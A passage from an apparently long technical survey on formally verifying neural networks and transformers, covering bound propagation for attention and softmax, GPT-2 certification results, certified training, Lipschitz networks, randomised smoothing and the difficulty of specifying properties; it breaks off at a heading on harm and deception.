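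The error matters most when q and k depend on the same input. If both equal x, the product is x², which is never negative. The first plane becomes −2x − 1 and the second 2x − 1, and both can fall to −3. IBP multiplies the ends of the intervals and gets a lower bound of −1, so CROWN with a fixed plane gives a looser bound than IBP, the method that needs the least computation.

The transformer verifier by Shi and colleagues always uses the first plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), so they write the pair of planes as a ReLU and give it the adjustable lower line from α-CROWN. The result is a mixture,

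(1 − α)·(first plane) + α·(second plane)

which is a true lower limit for every α from 0 to 1. With α = ½ the x terms cancel in the example, and the limit rises from −3 to −1. Gradient steps find good values of α for all the products together, much as they do for ReLU slopes.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten models that classify the sentiment of reviews. For 140 tasks per model, they searched for the largest change to the numbers representing one word that they could prove harmless. On one-layer models, the method did about as well as the older verifier. On six-layer models, the change it could prove harmless was up to 3.6 times as large. The gain grows with depth because a tighter limit in one layer also tightens the limits in the layers after it. A simpler rule that picks one of the two planes for each product increased the provable change by at most a factor of 1.8 and sometimes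 did worse than the older verifier.

A verifier can also keep the product as a polynomial instead of replacing it with a plane, as Zhang and colleagues do in their work on GPT-2. In the example they would keep x², which lies between 0 and 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1, so the lower limit is exact. But multiplying two expressions with h terms each gives h² terms, so they keep the largest and bound the rest with intervals.

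### Weights that sum to one

Softmax adds a different problem, because every weight depends on every score. Suppose three tokens have the values 10, 11 and 12, and each score lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Each weight then lies between 0.251 and 0.427. A verifier that treats the weights as independent calculates the output's upper limit by setting all three to 0.427, which gives 0.427 × 33 = 14.1. The true output cannot exceed 12, because softmax weights always sum to 1, while these sum to 1.28.

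If the verifier keeps the condition that the weights sum to one, it starts by assigning 0.251 to each token, which leaves 0.247 to distribute. It assigns as much of this as possible to the token with value 12 and the rest to the token with value 11, and the limit falls to 11.18.

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent weights | 8.28 | 14.10 |
| Weights that sum to one | 10.82 | 11.18 |
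| Exact, for these score intervals | 10.86 | 11.14 |

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the last row quickly. If all scores but one are fixed, the average either only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases. Its highest and lowest values therefore occur when each score is at one end or the other of its interval. With n tokens this leaves 2^n combinations, but nearly all can be skipped. For the upper limit, the tokens with the largest values should have high scores and the others low scores, so the verifier sorts the tokens by value and tries each possible cut-off. In the example, the four candidates give averages of 11 with no high scores, 11.14 with one, 11.12 with two and 11 with three.

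Sorting is not a matrix product, but it takes negligible time compared with computing the score intervals and the bounds for the surrounding layers.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi combined this step with CROWN and tested the combination on small attention models that classify handwritten digits. The table shows the share of correctly classified images for which each method proved robustness.

| Task | Patches per image | ε | CROWN | With exact softmax |
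|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

On selected small attention blocks, the method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per problem, α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds. In one of these settings, the exact softmax formula proved 62.5% of the properties, while branch and bound, with a limit of 600 seconds, proved 50% despite using several thousand times as much computing time.

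The gains were smaller on complete transformer blocks, where more layers follow the attention. On pictures of clothing, the model classified 70.8% of test images correctly, but the share with a proof at ε = 0.02 rose only from 5.6% to 14.0%.

No sound method that uses only the score intervals can give a tighter limit than the exact softmax. The remaining looseness comes from the bounds on the values and from the intervals, which do not capture that the scores depend on the same input. On artificial problems with 128 tokens, the exact softmax closed about a fifth of the gap between the limit from an earlier softmax bound and the best result of an attack.

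### Normalisation and depth

Transformers also normalise each token's numbers, usually by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This can magnify small changes. If a token had only two numbers, 1.0 and 1.1, normalisation would turn them into −1 and 1. Lowering the second number to 0.9 would swap the results, so a change of 0.2 in one input would move each output by 2.

Many of the transformers in verification research avoid this step. The models in *Vertex-Softmax* have no layer normalisation, and those that Liu and colleagues tested leave out the division. The competition's two vision transformers use batch normalisation, which multiplies by fixed constants after training.

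These two networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, one has two layers and splits an image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. They classify about 60% of test images correctly. Each of the 200 properties lets every pixel change by up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. ACT's 200 claimed proofs are hard to check, and no other tool proved more than 123 properties. The winner proved every property of VGG-16, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of attention, because the creators of the transformer benchmark removed the properties that a method like CROWN could already prove easily.

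GPT-2 divides by the standard deviation when it normalises. To reduce how much this widens the bounds, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that d normalised numbers have a mean of zero and squares that sum to d, so none can be larger than √(d − 1). For GPT-2's width of 768, this limit is about 28. It is loose, but it does not depend on ε or on how much error has built up in earlier layers. They measured its effect on a small two-layer test transformer, and the table shows the average width of the output bounds.

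| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 63.7 | 76.6 |
| Polynomials only | 1.10 | 4,481 |
| Polynomials, weights sum to one | 0.70 | 656 |
| Polynomials, normalisation limit | 1.10 | 8.3 |
| Polynomials, both constraints | 0.70 | 7.6 |

At the small radius, the result depends on the condition on the weights. At the large radius, unconstrained polynomials do far worse than IBP, and the normalisation limit prevents most of the growth.

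On a test transformer with four layers, computing a new enclosure at every layer proved nothing in the third and fourth. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat everything before the layer of interest as one function and replace it with its tangent at the original input. The tangent's slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one column for each input number. Errors no longer compound from layer to layer, but the verifier must bound how far the function curves away from its tangent.

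### GPT-2

To prove that a head in GPT-2 keeps giving the most weight to the same token, Zhang and colleagues only need to show that the token's score stays the highest, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. They therefore don't have to bound softmax. In the input set, every number that represents a token can change by up to ε. The table shows the share of cases each method certified. The attack column gives the share in which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on what any sound method could prove.

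| Model and layer | ε | Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | IBP | Attack | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

CROWN barely works after one layer of GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its linear bounds for softmax, which grow enormously at the layer's width. Their own method's results are close to the attack's in the first layer but not in the second.

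The second-layer results are also weaker as guarantees, because Zhang and colleagues only estimate from samples how far the function curves. They use 30 samples in a set with 6,144 dimensions, which could easily miss the worst point. The paper calls the results sound because a strict limit also exists, but a proof would have to use that limit, and few properties could be proved with it. In 450 checks, attacks found no counterexample to a certified result. This is good evidence that the estimate is usually large enough, but it is not a proof. The first-layer results do not need the estimate.

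Those first-layer proofs can reveal differences that are not visible in individual examples. Earlier research had given two heads in GPT-2 the same role of finding the previous copy of a repeated word. Using 60 sentences with a repeated name and ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues proved that one head keeps its target in every sentence, but they could prove this for the other head in only one.

With ε = 0.002, they also certified in 45 of 50 cases that GPT-2's top-ranked next token stays ahead of the rest of the top 20. Against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the number fell to 20 of 50. Both results use the sampled estimate.

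These input sets are all tiny. An ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the set contains no text other than the original. A proof for such a set shows that the model's calculation is stable, but not that the model gives the same answer when somebody rephrases a question.

### Joining proofs of separate parts

A verifier could avoid much of the growth with depth by proving a property of each part of a model and then combining the proofs. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from software verification, each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The proofs can be combined if each part's guarantee implies the next part's assumption.

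Suppose the first block of a network always turns inputs between 0 and 1 into values between 2 and 3. If the second block gives a safe output for all values between 1.5 and 3.5, the whole network is safe for those inputs. If the proof for the second block covers only values between 2.4 and 2.6, the two proofs can't be combined to show that the network is safe, even though each is correct.

Verifying a transformer block by block suits accelerators. Once the sets of values allowed between blocks are fixed, each block is a separate problem, so many chips can work at once and each needs memory for only one block. Choosing the sets is the hard part, because a larger set is more likely to contain the previous block's outputs but loosens the bounds on the next block.

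Duong, Shriver, Nguyen and Dwyer, some of whom develop the NeuralSAT verifier, presented assume-guarantee reasoning for neural networks at NeurIPS in 2025. The report by Ladner and colleagues also cites *ZonoGPT*, which Duong, Le and Nguyen posted in September 2026. *ZonoGPT* works towards a new way to represent sets of values in large GPT models.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verifies language models layer by layer. Researchers who want to understand a model often train a simpler network to imitate one of its layers. Only a few of the simpler network's neurons are active at a time, and each has a readable label, such as a topic. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far this network can differ from the real layer over a whole set of inputs, rather than a property of the model's answers. They treat the difference between the two as a single network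 and use a verifier to bound its output.

Their input set contains, for each word, all mixtures of the numbers that represent its synonyms, so it covers real rephrasings, unlike the sets in the GPT-2 experiments above. For the first layers of GPT-2, they proved that one type of stand-in differs from the layer by less than 1 in every output number. That difference is large, because changing the input moved the model's own values by similar amounts. The proved differences were larger for later layers. For layer 6, taking the verifier's bounds into account when training the stand-in cut the proved difference by about 90%.

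These proofs do not yet combine into a proof of the whole network. Bounds carried through all the earlier layers would be too loose, so Ladner and Althoff run sample sentences up to a layer and build its input set around the results. Other sentences from the original set could produce values outside it. To connect the proofs, the verifier has to show that the input set contains every possible output of the previous block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the set is about five times too small for that.

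Ladner and Althoff suggest spending more computing time on tighter bounds, enlarging the sets, or retraining parts of the model so that its outputs vary less. Retraining may be unavoidable, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of their tests. In those cases, the property that the prediction stays the same is false, so no verifier can prove it.

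### Covering all possible texts

Text changes by whole tokens, unlike an image, which can change slightly in every pixel. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 4 × 10^37 texts of exactly eight tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try every text. Bound propagation covers infinitely many inputs at once, but a box large enough to contain every possible token would let attention shift almost anywhere, making the bounds useless.

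The competition's language benchmark avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. The model first turns variations of a sentence, all with the same meaning, into 30 numbers each. The verifier then proves that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing these results. A new variation could still fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

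Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, a much simpler model of text. The automaton's state is a short list of numbers, which is multiplied by a fixed matrix for each token it reads. Existing algorithms can compare and check automata, and can analyze all the texts that fit a pattern without listing them.

The translation has two steps. For a given query, the weighted average in an attention layer can be computed one token at a time by updating two running sums, one for the values multiplied by their exponentials and one for the exponentials alone. This turns the layer into a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates a memory. The second step fills in a table called a Hankel matrix,

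H[p, s] = f(ps)

where p is the beginning of a text, s is its ending and f is the network's output for the two joined together. The number of independent rows in this table equals the number of states the automaton needs. If every extra token halves the output, for example, all rows are multiples of one another and a single state is enough. For a more complicated function, the method keeps only the most important states and accepts some error.

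The table quickly becomes too large to store as the texts get longer. If beginnings and endings are at most one token long, the table for GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,258 rows and 50,258 columns, which takes 10 GB at 32 bits per number. If they are at most two tokens long, the table takes about 25 million TB and still covers only texts of up to four tokens.

The theory covers one-layer transformers, and Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried it on a real one. They also describe a test that uses samples of a model's text to determine, with high confidence, whether the model and an automaton produce nearly the same distribution. Passing this test could justify using the automaton in place of the model for questions about typical behaviour. But two distributions that are close overall can still differ completely on rare texts, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

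### Looseness, speed or memory

Current evidence suggests that loose bounds limit proofs about transformers before computing speed does. In the second layer of GPT-2, CROWN certified 0.2% of cases and IBP 26.9%, and a faster chip would only produce the same results sooner. Zhang and colleagues got much better results in 22 seconds per input, so time was not the limit at that size either.

Faster hardware could still tighten the bounds somewhat. Most of the shortfall in GPT-2's second layer comes from the columns that Zhang and colleagues drop from the Jacobian. The time needed to compute the scores grows with the square of the number of columns, so keeping all 6,144 instead of 128 could take about 2,300 times as long, or 14 hours per input. A faster chip would make that more practical but would not remove the error from curvature, and more columns may not always help. On BERT-tiny, the share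 of certified outputs stayed between 90% and 96.7% as the number of columns varied from 32 to 1,024.

Time soon becomes a serious limit as models grow. GPT-2 medium has about three times as many weights as GPT-2, but verifying it took over 120 times as long, with a smaller radius and a lower success rate. On a model with billions of weights, full CROWN would run out of memory, since one layer's coefficient matrix can take up 67 TB. More memory would not tighten the bounds, which are already too loose by the second layer of GPT-2.

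## Cheaper guarantees: networks trained for verification, and certificates from sampling

How tight a bound is depends partly on the network, and developers can influence this through training, as the GPUPoly results showed. They can also build a network from layers whose sensitivity they know in advance, or accept a statistical guarantee that requires only ordinary runs of the network.

### Training on the bounds

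A classifier learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the right label's score falls behind the others. If m_i is the margin of the right label over label i, the usual loss is

log(1 + sum over i of exp(−m_i))

For local robustness, training should lower the largest loss anywhere in the input set, but finding that value is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack can find, which may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training uses an upper bound on the maximum, computed by replacing each m_i with a verifier's lower limit on it. When the limits come from IBP, this bound is the IBP loss. Gradient steps change the weights so that the limits rise, which makes the finished network easy to bound. IBP needs so little arithmetic that the limits can be computed at every training step.

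Training on the IBP loss alone costs a lot of accuracy. MTL-IBP, a method from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), therefore mixes it with the loss from an attack:

(1 − α)·(attack loss) + α·(IBP loss)

Here α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. Suppose there is one rival label, an attack lowers the margin to 1, and IBP's lower limit on the margin is −4. The loss is 0.31 for the attack and 4.02 for IBP, and with α = 0.01 the mixture is 0.35. The mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so the guarantee comes from a verifier that checks the finished network, not from the training.

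In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 2/255, where each colour value can change by up to two of its 255 steps, a well-tuned IBP network classified 71.4% of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 55.5%. An MTL-IBP network achieved 79.9% and 64.5%.

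### Why loose bounds can train better

Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds often gives worse results. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of bounds. Training with IBP gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while training with CROWN gave only 70.2%. They also proved that if training always found the best weights, a method whose bounds are never looser than another's could not do worse, so the difficulty must lie in the search for good weights.

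One cause is that some tight bounds jump. CROWN's usual rule switches the lower slope of an unstable neuron from 0 to 1 when u reaches |l|. For a neuron with l = −1, the lower limit on the ReLU is 0 at u = 0.999 but drops to −1 at u = 1. A tiny change in one weight can therefore make the loss jump, which the gradient does not predict. Other tight bounds are continuous but strongly nonlinear in the weights, so the gradient is reliable only over very short steps.

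*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses this problem by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. With this averaging, tight bounds gave better results than the best earlier methods in many settings. Faster hardware would help because tight bounds take far more arithmetic than IBP, and training computes them at every step.

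### The price in accuracy and computing time

The 2026 competition included a benchmark of six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. TinyImageNet has larger photographs in 200 classes.

| Images | ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
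|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 7 layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 7 layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 7 layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

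Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and those took more than 830 hours. The timeouts also make it unclear which of the first two networks is more robust. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6% and the other's 72.6%.

A faster chip would probably settle few of these cases. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds. This reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208 but did not change their comparison of training methods. A chip ten times faster has about the same effect as a time limit ten times longer, so it would not have changed the comparison either.

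The 66.04% in the first row is slightly better than the 65.08% reported in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). That paper's method, AD-CERT, trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained one while also lowering the IBP loss. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues achieved 30.67% certified and 39.75% standard accuracy. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 14.12% certified and 28.62% standard accuracy at ε = 1/255.

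Many of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings with separate images, the results were worse in almost all cases. They also found little progress at larger radii. At ε = 8/255, a well-tuned network trained with plain IBP, a method from 2018, reached 35.35%, and one trained with MTL-IBP reached 35.27%.

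Training for verification reduced accuracy. At ε = 2/255, AD-CERT's network classified 79.21% of images correctly, compared with 88.67% for the adversarially trained network it imitated. The adversarially trained network still classified 72.41% correctly under a strong attack, so it may well be the more robust of the two, but α,β-CROWN could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. At ε = 8/255, the loss in standard accuracy was almost 20 percentage points.

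Training can also shorten the search by making unstable neurons stable. In the worst case, removing ten unstable neurons saves as much time as using a chip a thousand times faster. The IBP-R method penalises the area between a ReLU and its bounding lines, which is |l|·u/2 for an unstable neuron and zero for a stable one. In De Palma's tests at ε = 2/255, IBP-R reached a certified accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 63.2% for MTL-IBP. Many developers also penalise the absolute values of the weights. This pushes many weights towards zero, which also directly narrows IBP's intervals.

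### Networks with limited sensitivity

A Lipschitz constant L limits how sensitive a network is. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most L·d. Distance here usually means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the label then cannot change within a radius of

margin / (√2 · L)

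The factor √2 allows for the highest score falling while another score rises. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. Computing it takes one ordinary run of the network and one division, with no verifier.

Such a radius is not directly comparable with ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 2/255 moves the image by √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.43. A radius of 0.35 therefore does not cover every change of up to 2/255 per value.

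The simplest way to find L is to multiply the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the most the layer can stretch any input. In the earlier example of ten layers that each compute a sum and a difference, every layer stretches every input by exactly √2, so the product is 32. This is the true value, whereas IBP's intervals grew 1,024-fold. Ordinary layers stretch some directions much more than others. If one layer stretches an input a lot, the next may stretch it only a little, so the product is usually far too large.

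Developers therefore build networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Ordinary gradient steps would destroy this property. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead update each matrix by multiplying it by exp(A), where A is a small matrix whose transpose is −A. The result is a small rotation, so the matrix stays orthogonal. For small steps, they replace the exponential with

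I + A + A²/2

In two dimensions, a rotation by 0.01 radians then has an error of less than one part in a million. The method corrects accumulated errors once per pass through the training data. It adds at most five matrix multiplications per update, so it suits accelerators well.

The LipNeXt networks trained on ImageNet have one to two billion parameters, while earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had 32 million or fewer. Their certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1 was up to 8 percentage points higher. Attention has no simple limit on its sensitivity, so LipNeXt mixes information by shifting some of each position's numbers to its neighbours. The method therefore doesn't carry over directly to today's language models, which use attention.

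SortNet, a Lipschitz network designed for limits on how much each pixel can change, has higher certified accuracy than ReLU networks at large perturbation radii but lower at small ones. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues on CIFAR-10, SortNet reached 40.39% at ε = 8/255, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT. At ε = 2/255, SortNet reached 56.94% and AD-CERT 65.08%.

Rounding matters for these certificates too. If each of 100 layers had a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the product would be 1.105, and the stated radius would be about 10% too large.

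### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with the standard certificate, from 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

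R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. The formula covers the worst case. Of all the sets of images that the noise could hit with probability p, the one that loses probability fastest as the input moves is everything on one side of a flat boundary, at right angles to the movement. Even then, the label keeps more than half of the votes until the input has moved by R.

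Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 runs to choose the label and another 10,000 to estimate p, with σ = 0.25 and a confidence of 99.9%. If 9,900 of the 10,000 runs return "cat", then at that confidence p is at least 98.65%, so Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 2.21 and the radius is 0.55.

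More runs increase the radius only slowly. The table shows the largest radius possible with these settings, which is reached only when every run returns the same label.

| Runs | Lower limit on p | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 0.95 |

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but makes the images harder to recognise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that the certificate applies to any network, but that networks trained only on clean images do poorly on noisy ones. Developers therefore usually have to train with noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

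The guarantee differs from a proof in two ways. It holds only with a stated confidence, so at 99.9%, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still change its answer within the radius. A company that wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times and takes a vote for each answer.

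Ordinary inference hardware suits this method well. All the runs use the same weights, so a chip can process them as one large batch, without coefficient matrices or a search. Because the formula applies to any classifier, it covers the network as the chip computes it, including rounding. Smoothing could therefore use the fast 4-bit arithmetic that is of little use to verifiers, provided the network stays accurate and the noise is close enough to Gaussian.

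Certification is still slow because it takes so many runs. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 runs each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image. For a language model with 7 billion weights and a text of 1,000 tokens, 100,000 runs would take about an hour on a Rubin GPU at its peak 32-bit rate and half a minute at 4 bits. The certificate would cover small changes to the numbers that represent the tokens, and the model would have to keep working with noise in those numbers.

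### Guarantees about averages and probabilities

RRISE avoids most of the sampling by training a second network to predict the result of smoothing. This network's predictions can be wrong, so RRISE corrects them with conformal calibration, a statistical technique that measures errors on examples the network has not seen.

In a simple version, a developer computes the full smoothing certificate for 999 images and records how much the predicted radius exceeds the certified radius for each image. Suppose the 950th smallest of these errors is 0.10. The developer then subtracts 0.10 from every future prediction, so a predicted radius of 0.45 becomes 0.35. If new images come from the same source as the 999, then at least 95% of the time the corrected radius will be no larger than the one the full certificate would give.

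This guarantee is an average over inputs, so it could fail for every image of a rare type and still hold overall. It also no longer applies if an attacker chooses which images to submit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* accepts a similar average guarantee in return for a test that needs less computation, and keeps the full certificate for calibration and as a fallback.

Conformal methods can also return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Robust versions keep this guarantee when someone changes the input slightly, but they can need many samples. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), a smoothing method with 64 samples per image returned all ten CIFAR-10 labels for every test image, so the sets were uninformative. Lipschitz-bounded networks can provide the robust guarantee without this sampling.

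Probabilistic verification checks whether a property holds with at least a given probability when the inputs follow a known distribution. If 10,000 inputs sampled at random from that distribution all pass a test, the failure rate is below 0.07% with 99.9% confidence. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) replaces sampling with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds the probability within each case, and adds up the bounds.

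The two-input network from earlier shows how this works. Suppose x1 and x2 are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the property is z ≤ 2.5. CROWN's limit, z ≤ x1 + 2, proves the property wherever x1 is at most ½, so its probability is at least 75%. If that is not enough, the verifier splits on y1:

- If y1 is negative, z is at most 2. This case contributes its full probability of 50%.
- If y1 is non-negative, CROWN gives z ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This proves the property except in a small corner with a probability of 1/24, so the case contributes at least 45.8%.

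The total is 95.8% after one split and 100% after also splitting on y2. Wang and Tsiotras proved that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and it outperformed earlier methods on networks with many inputs. The probabilities are easy to calculate for Gaussian inputs. For other distributions, the verifier may need numerical integration or sampling, and sampling makes the result statistical again.

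Even knowing the exact probability that a property holds does not rule out an attack. If the network failed only in a region as tiny as the one imagined earlier for the handwritten 7, the property would hold with probability almost exactly 1, but an attacker who found the region could still exploit it.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Work per input | What it guarantees | Effect on accuracy |
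|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training and a verifier | milliseconds to more than 1,000 s | a proof for the original network | about 5 to 20 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 than with adversarial training |
| Lipschitz network | one run | a proof for the original network, if rounding is under control | depends on the radius, and limits the choice of architecture |
| Randomised smoothing | often 10,000 to 100,000 runs | the smoothed classifier's answer, with a stated confidence | lower, because the network has to recognise noisy inputs |
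| Smoothing with a calibrated predictor | about one run, after calibration | a correct radius for a stated share of inputs | as for smoothing |
| BaB-prob | a branch-and-bound search | a minimum probability under a stated distribution | none |

For a small controller, BaB-prob or an ordinary verifier may be practical without changing the network. For large image classifiers, Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing have scaled much further than certified training with IBP. However, their certificates usually limit the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images, which allows only tiny changes per pixel if every pixel in a large image changes. A full-size ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so if they all change by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees robustness only up to about 0.66/255 per value.

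## Which properties of an AI system can be stated and proved

A verifier needs a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs, both written as formulas. Limits on pixel values are easy to write this way, but people who use an AI system usually care more about whether its answers are correct or harmless. For many properties, nobody knows how to write the formulas. The table lists five kinds of property, roughly from easiest to hardest to state.

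| Property | Allowed inputs | Condition on the output | Would a faster chip help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on a controller | ranges of distance, angle and speed | a numerical limit | yes |
| Local robustness | a box around one image | the same label | yes, if the bounds are tight enough |
| Monotonicity | pairs of inputs that differ in one value | no fall when that value rises | yes |
| Robustness to rewording | all texts with the same meaning | the same answer | only for a substitute set |
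| No deception or harm | every situation the system may meet | no agreed formula | no |

### Properties that fit a formula

Limits on a controller are easy to state because its inputs and outputs are physical quantities. Engineers can still choose the wrong limits, as they did with one ACAS Xu property, which 35 networks violated in harmless ways. Once the limits are right, a faster chip lets the verifier search more subproblems in the same time and cover a wider range of inputs.

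Local robustness means that a classifier gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from those of a given image. This is precise, but the limit ε stands in for a vaguer idea, that the image still looks the same to a person. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then at ε = 0.5 every image can be changed into the same uniformly grey picture. A classifier gives that picture only one label, so it cannot label a 7 and a 1 correctly and be robust around both. Faster chips can extend proofs to larger classifiers, but people still have to choose a sensible ε.

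Monotonicity means that the output never falls when one chosen input rises and the others stay the same. A bank might require this of a network that scores loan applicants, so that a higher income never lowers the score. In symbols,

f(x + t·e_k) ≥ f(x) for all t ≥ 0

where e_k is 1 for the chosen input and 0 for the others, and both points lie in X. The formula compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's original specification language could not express. Its successor, VNN-LIB 2.0, came out in 2026 and can, as Ladner and colleagues report.

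The two-input network z = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) shows how a proof can work. The slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, so the slope of z with respect to x1 lies between 0 and 2 for every input, which proves that z never falls as x1 rises. For x2, the same method gives a slope between −1 and 1, which doesn't establish whether z can fall as x2 rises. It can, because at x1 = 0, raising x2 from −1 to 0 lowers z from 1 to 0. In larger networks, bounding the slopes takes a chain of matrix products, so this work suits accelerators too.

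### Sentences and boxes

No formula describes all the texts that mean the same as a given sentence. The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, replaces that set with a box around the embeddings of sample rewordings. Each embedding is a list of 30 numbers that a language model computes from one rewording.

The proof covers only the small classifier that reads the embeddings, not the language model that made them, which could place a new rewording outside the box. Suppose the 30 numbers vary independently and someone draws the box around n sample rewordings. A new rewording from the same source then lands inside with probability

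((n − 1)/(n + 1))^30

which is 0.2% for 10 samples, 55% for 100 and 94% for 1,000. Correlations between the numbers would change these figures, and a kind of rewording that is missing from the samples could fall outside every time.

The language model may also place sentences with opposite meanings in the same box, such as "You can take this with alcohol" and "You can't take this with alcohol," which differ by only a short ending. A proof that the classifier gives one answer throughout that box then guarantees that it is wrong about one of the two sentences.

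α,β-CROWN already decides every safeNLP property in the competition, so a faster chip would add nothing there. Including the language model in the proof would make the guarantee more meaningful, but current bounds on language models are too loose for that.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a claim about every input in a set is tractable only if the set has a symbolic description, such as a pattern. The set of messages that contain a 16-digit number has such a description, but the set of polite requests does not.

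Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same text can differ. A specification therefore has to limit the probability of certain outputs or fix the random choices. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan et al., 2023) notes this randomness and predicts that methods which work on a model's weights will not scale to language models. It recommends research on methods that run the model without examining its weights. These can estimate how often the model fails but do not replace a proof.

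### Harm and deception

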